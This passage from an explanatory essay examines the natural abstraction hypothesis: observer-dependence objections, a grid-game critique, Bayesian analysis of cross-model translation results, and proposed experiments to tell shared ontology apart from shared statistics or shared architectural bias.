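Kulveit is most concerned about moral concepts. If a model's concept of "good" is natural, it should still match ours when the model optimises strongly for it. If the concept is convergent only under narrow conditions, it might match ours in every ordinary case but differ under strong optimisation. Kulveit doesn't know which is true, and a high score on ordinary examples couldn't settle it.

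### Does naturalness depend on the observer?

Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, put a different objection to Wentworth. The pressure of a gas is useful to people because we care about large-scale effects, but it seems useless to an agent that cares only about one molecule's position. Wentworth replied that, without extremely precise measurements, nothing predicts the molecule's later position better than pressure, volume and temperature do, because collisions quickly magnify small errors.

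Soto took this to mean that natural abstractions depend on an observer's senses, and Wentworth agreed. An agent that could measure every molecule precisely would need a different summary.

In discussing goals, Wentworth compared some agents to players who don't find out how to win a game until late in it. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information, which requires concepts that are useful for many purposes. Soto added that capable agents can extend their senses, for example by building a thermal camera, so their abstractions may become more alike over time. Neither had a number for how much more alike they might become.

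Another critic of the hypothesis describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares. One agent earns points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A second earns points for black squares in the middle and white ones around the rim. If both need short programs, the first will probably sort squares into "top" and "bottom", and the second into "middle" and "rim". The two agents would then use different concepts even though they see the same world through the same senses.

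This shows that goals can produce concepts that other agents have no use for. It is weaker evidence against natural latents, because the squares start out random and independent, so the grid has no natural latent except a constant. Once an agent has finished playing, an observer who knows both agents' goals could tell from either the left or the right half of the grid which agent had played. The player's identity would also explain everything the halves have in common, so it would be a natural latent, even though neither agent needed the concept while playing.

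Critics also worry that the hypothesis could become impossible to refute. If defenders attribute every failure to converge to different senses, surroundings, resources or goals, they are left with only the claim that similar systems learn similar things. Some defenders answer that each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and that weaker agents use only some of them. This version can be tested, because it implies that two models should differ mainly in which concepts they lack, rather than having slightly different versions of each concept along a continuous range.

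To be testable, a claim that something is natural should specify the observations, how they divide into parts, and which learners it covers. For example, "temperature is natural" would have to be expanded to something like "temperature is natural for anyone who measures separate chunks of a gas with ordinary instruments."

### Results that every explanation predicts

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change our minds. For two rival explanations, E₁ and E₂,

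odds after the result = odds before × P(result | E₁) / P(result | E₂)

If both explanations give the result the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

Suppose a translator works between two text models trained on similar web pages. The table starts with four equally likely accounts of how the models are related, and the percentages are invented:

| Main explanation | Before | Chance that translation works | After |
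|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ontology | 25% | 95% | 33% |
| Shared statistics | 25% | 95% | 33% |
| Shared bias | 25% | 95% | 33% |
| No common structure | 25% | 5% | 2% |

The successful translation nearly eliminates the last account and raises the probability of each of the other three, including a shared ontology, from 25% to 33%. It is therefore evidence for a shared ontology, but the three accounts remain equally likely.

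Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because success is equally likely under each explanation, so further successes leave their relative odds unchanged. Even if one explanation made success slightly more likely, the 20 translations among five models wouldn't be 20 separate pieces of evidence, because they all draw on the same five models.

The general evidence that Wentworth and Lorell cite for convergence has a similar weakness. They note that people understand one another, that neural networks contain many structures people can interpret, and that researchers can successfully merge separate networks. These are good reasons to think that concepts often converge. But people have similar brains, and most of the networks learned from data that people produced, so we would also expect all three observations if shared data or shared biases caused most of the convergence.

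A result changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose translation works between two models whose data come from the same world but have very different patterns. If this had an 80% chance under shared ontology and a 20% chance under shared statistics, even odds would become 4 to 1 in favor of shared ontology.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

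The table sets out what each explanation predicts in its simplest form.

| Test | Shared ontology | Shared statistics | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same world, separate data with different patterns | Translation survives | Translation gets worse as the patterns diverge | Translation survives if the designs are alike |
| Same patterns, but no common world behind them | Translation fails, unless patterns alone can supply the concepts | Translation works | Translation works if the designs are alike |
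| Same data, different training objectives | Translation survives if both tasks need the same concepts | Translation survives if both tasks use the same patterns | Translation gets worse |
| Changing one matched variable inside each model | Same effects, even in unusual combinations | Same effects on ordinary inputs, but perhaps not on unusual ones | Similar effects only in similar designs |
| Measuring mediation and redundancy | Variables that satisfy both translate best, even between very different models | Any strong pattern translates, whether or not it satisfies both | Neither condition predicts what translates |

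No single row is enough evidence. If translation still worked between models trained on separate data, for example, the cause could be shared concepts or similar designs, so researchers would also have to vary the designs. The single-camera video models show that this kind of separation is possible for visual geometry, but all 20 had the same architecture.

The test in the second row is the least decisive for natural abstractions. A model learns only from its data, so similar models should learn the same things from two data sets with exactly the same patterns. The network trained on Othello with scrambled names did so. Success on this test shows that translation doesn't require a common world, so other successes are weaker evidence of a common world. But it doesn't count against natural latents, because matching patterns have matching natural latents.

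The last row describes the most direct test of Wentworth and Lorell's theory, and the vec2vec experiments measured neither condition. Researchers could build an artificial world with both kinds of variable from the invented examples: a bit copied exactly into two observations, and a pair of bits that agree 90% of the time. They would make both kinds equally useful for the training tasks and train networks with many different architectures and objectives. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the copied bit should translate reliably between all the networks that learn the tasks, while the 90% pair should translate less well as the networks' designs diverge. If both translated equally well between very different networks, redundancy would not explain why networks share a concept.

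With real text, researchers could split long passages in half and test each feature that two models share. To measure redundancy, they would try to predict the feature from each half alone. These predictions must be very accurate for the theorem to guarantee much. Suppose a feature is present in half of all passages, and each half of a passage predicts it with 95% accuracy. The redundancy error is then 0.29 bits, so even if the other model's latent mediates perfectly, the theorem allows up to 0.57 bits of uncertainty about the feature, out of a possible 1. At 99% accuracy, the limit falls to 0.16 bits.

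Mediation is harder to measure. A single feature, such as whether a passage is about medicine, will never explain everything its two halves have in common, so researchers would have to test a large set of features together. They could check whether reading the first half still improves predictions of the second half when the predictor already has all the features. An improvement would show that the features don't mediate, but the lack of one wouldn't prove that they do, because the predictor may have been too weak to find the remaining connection.
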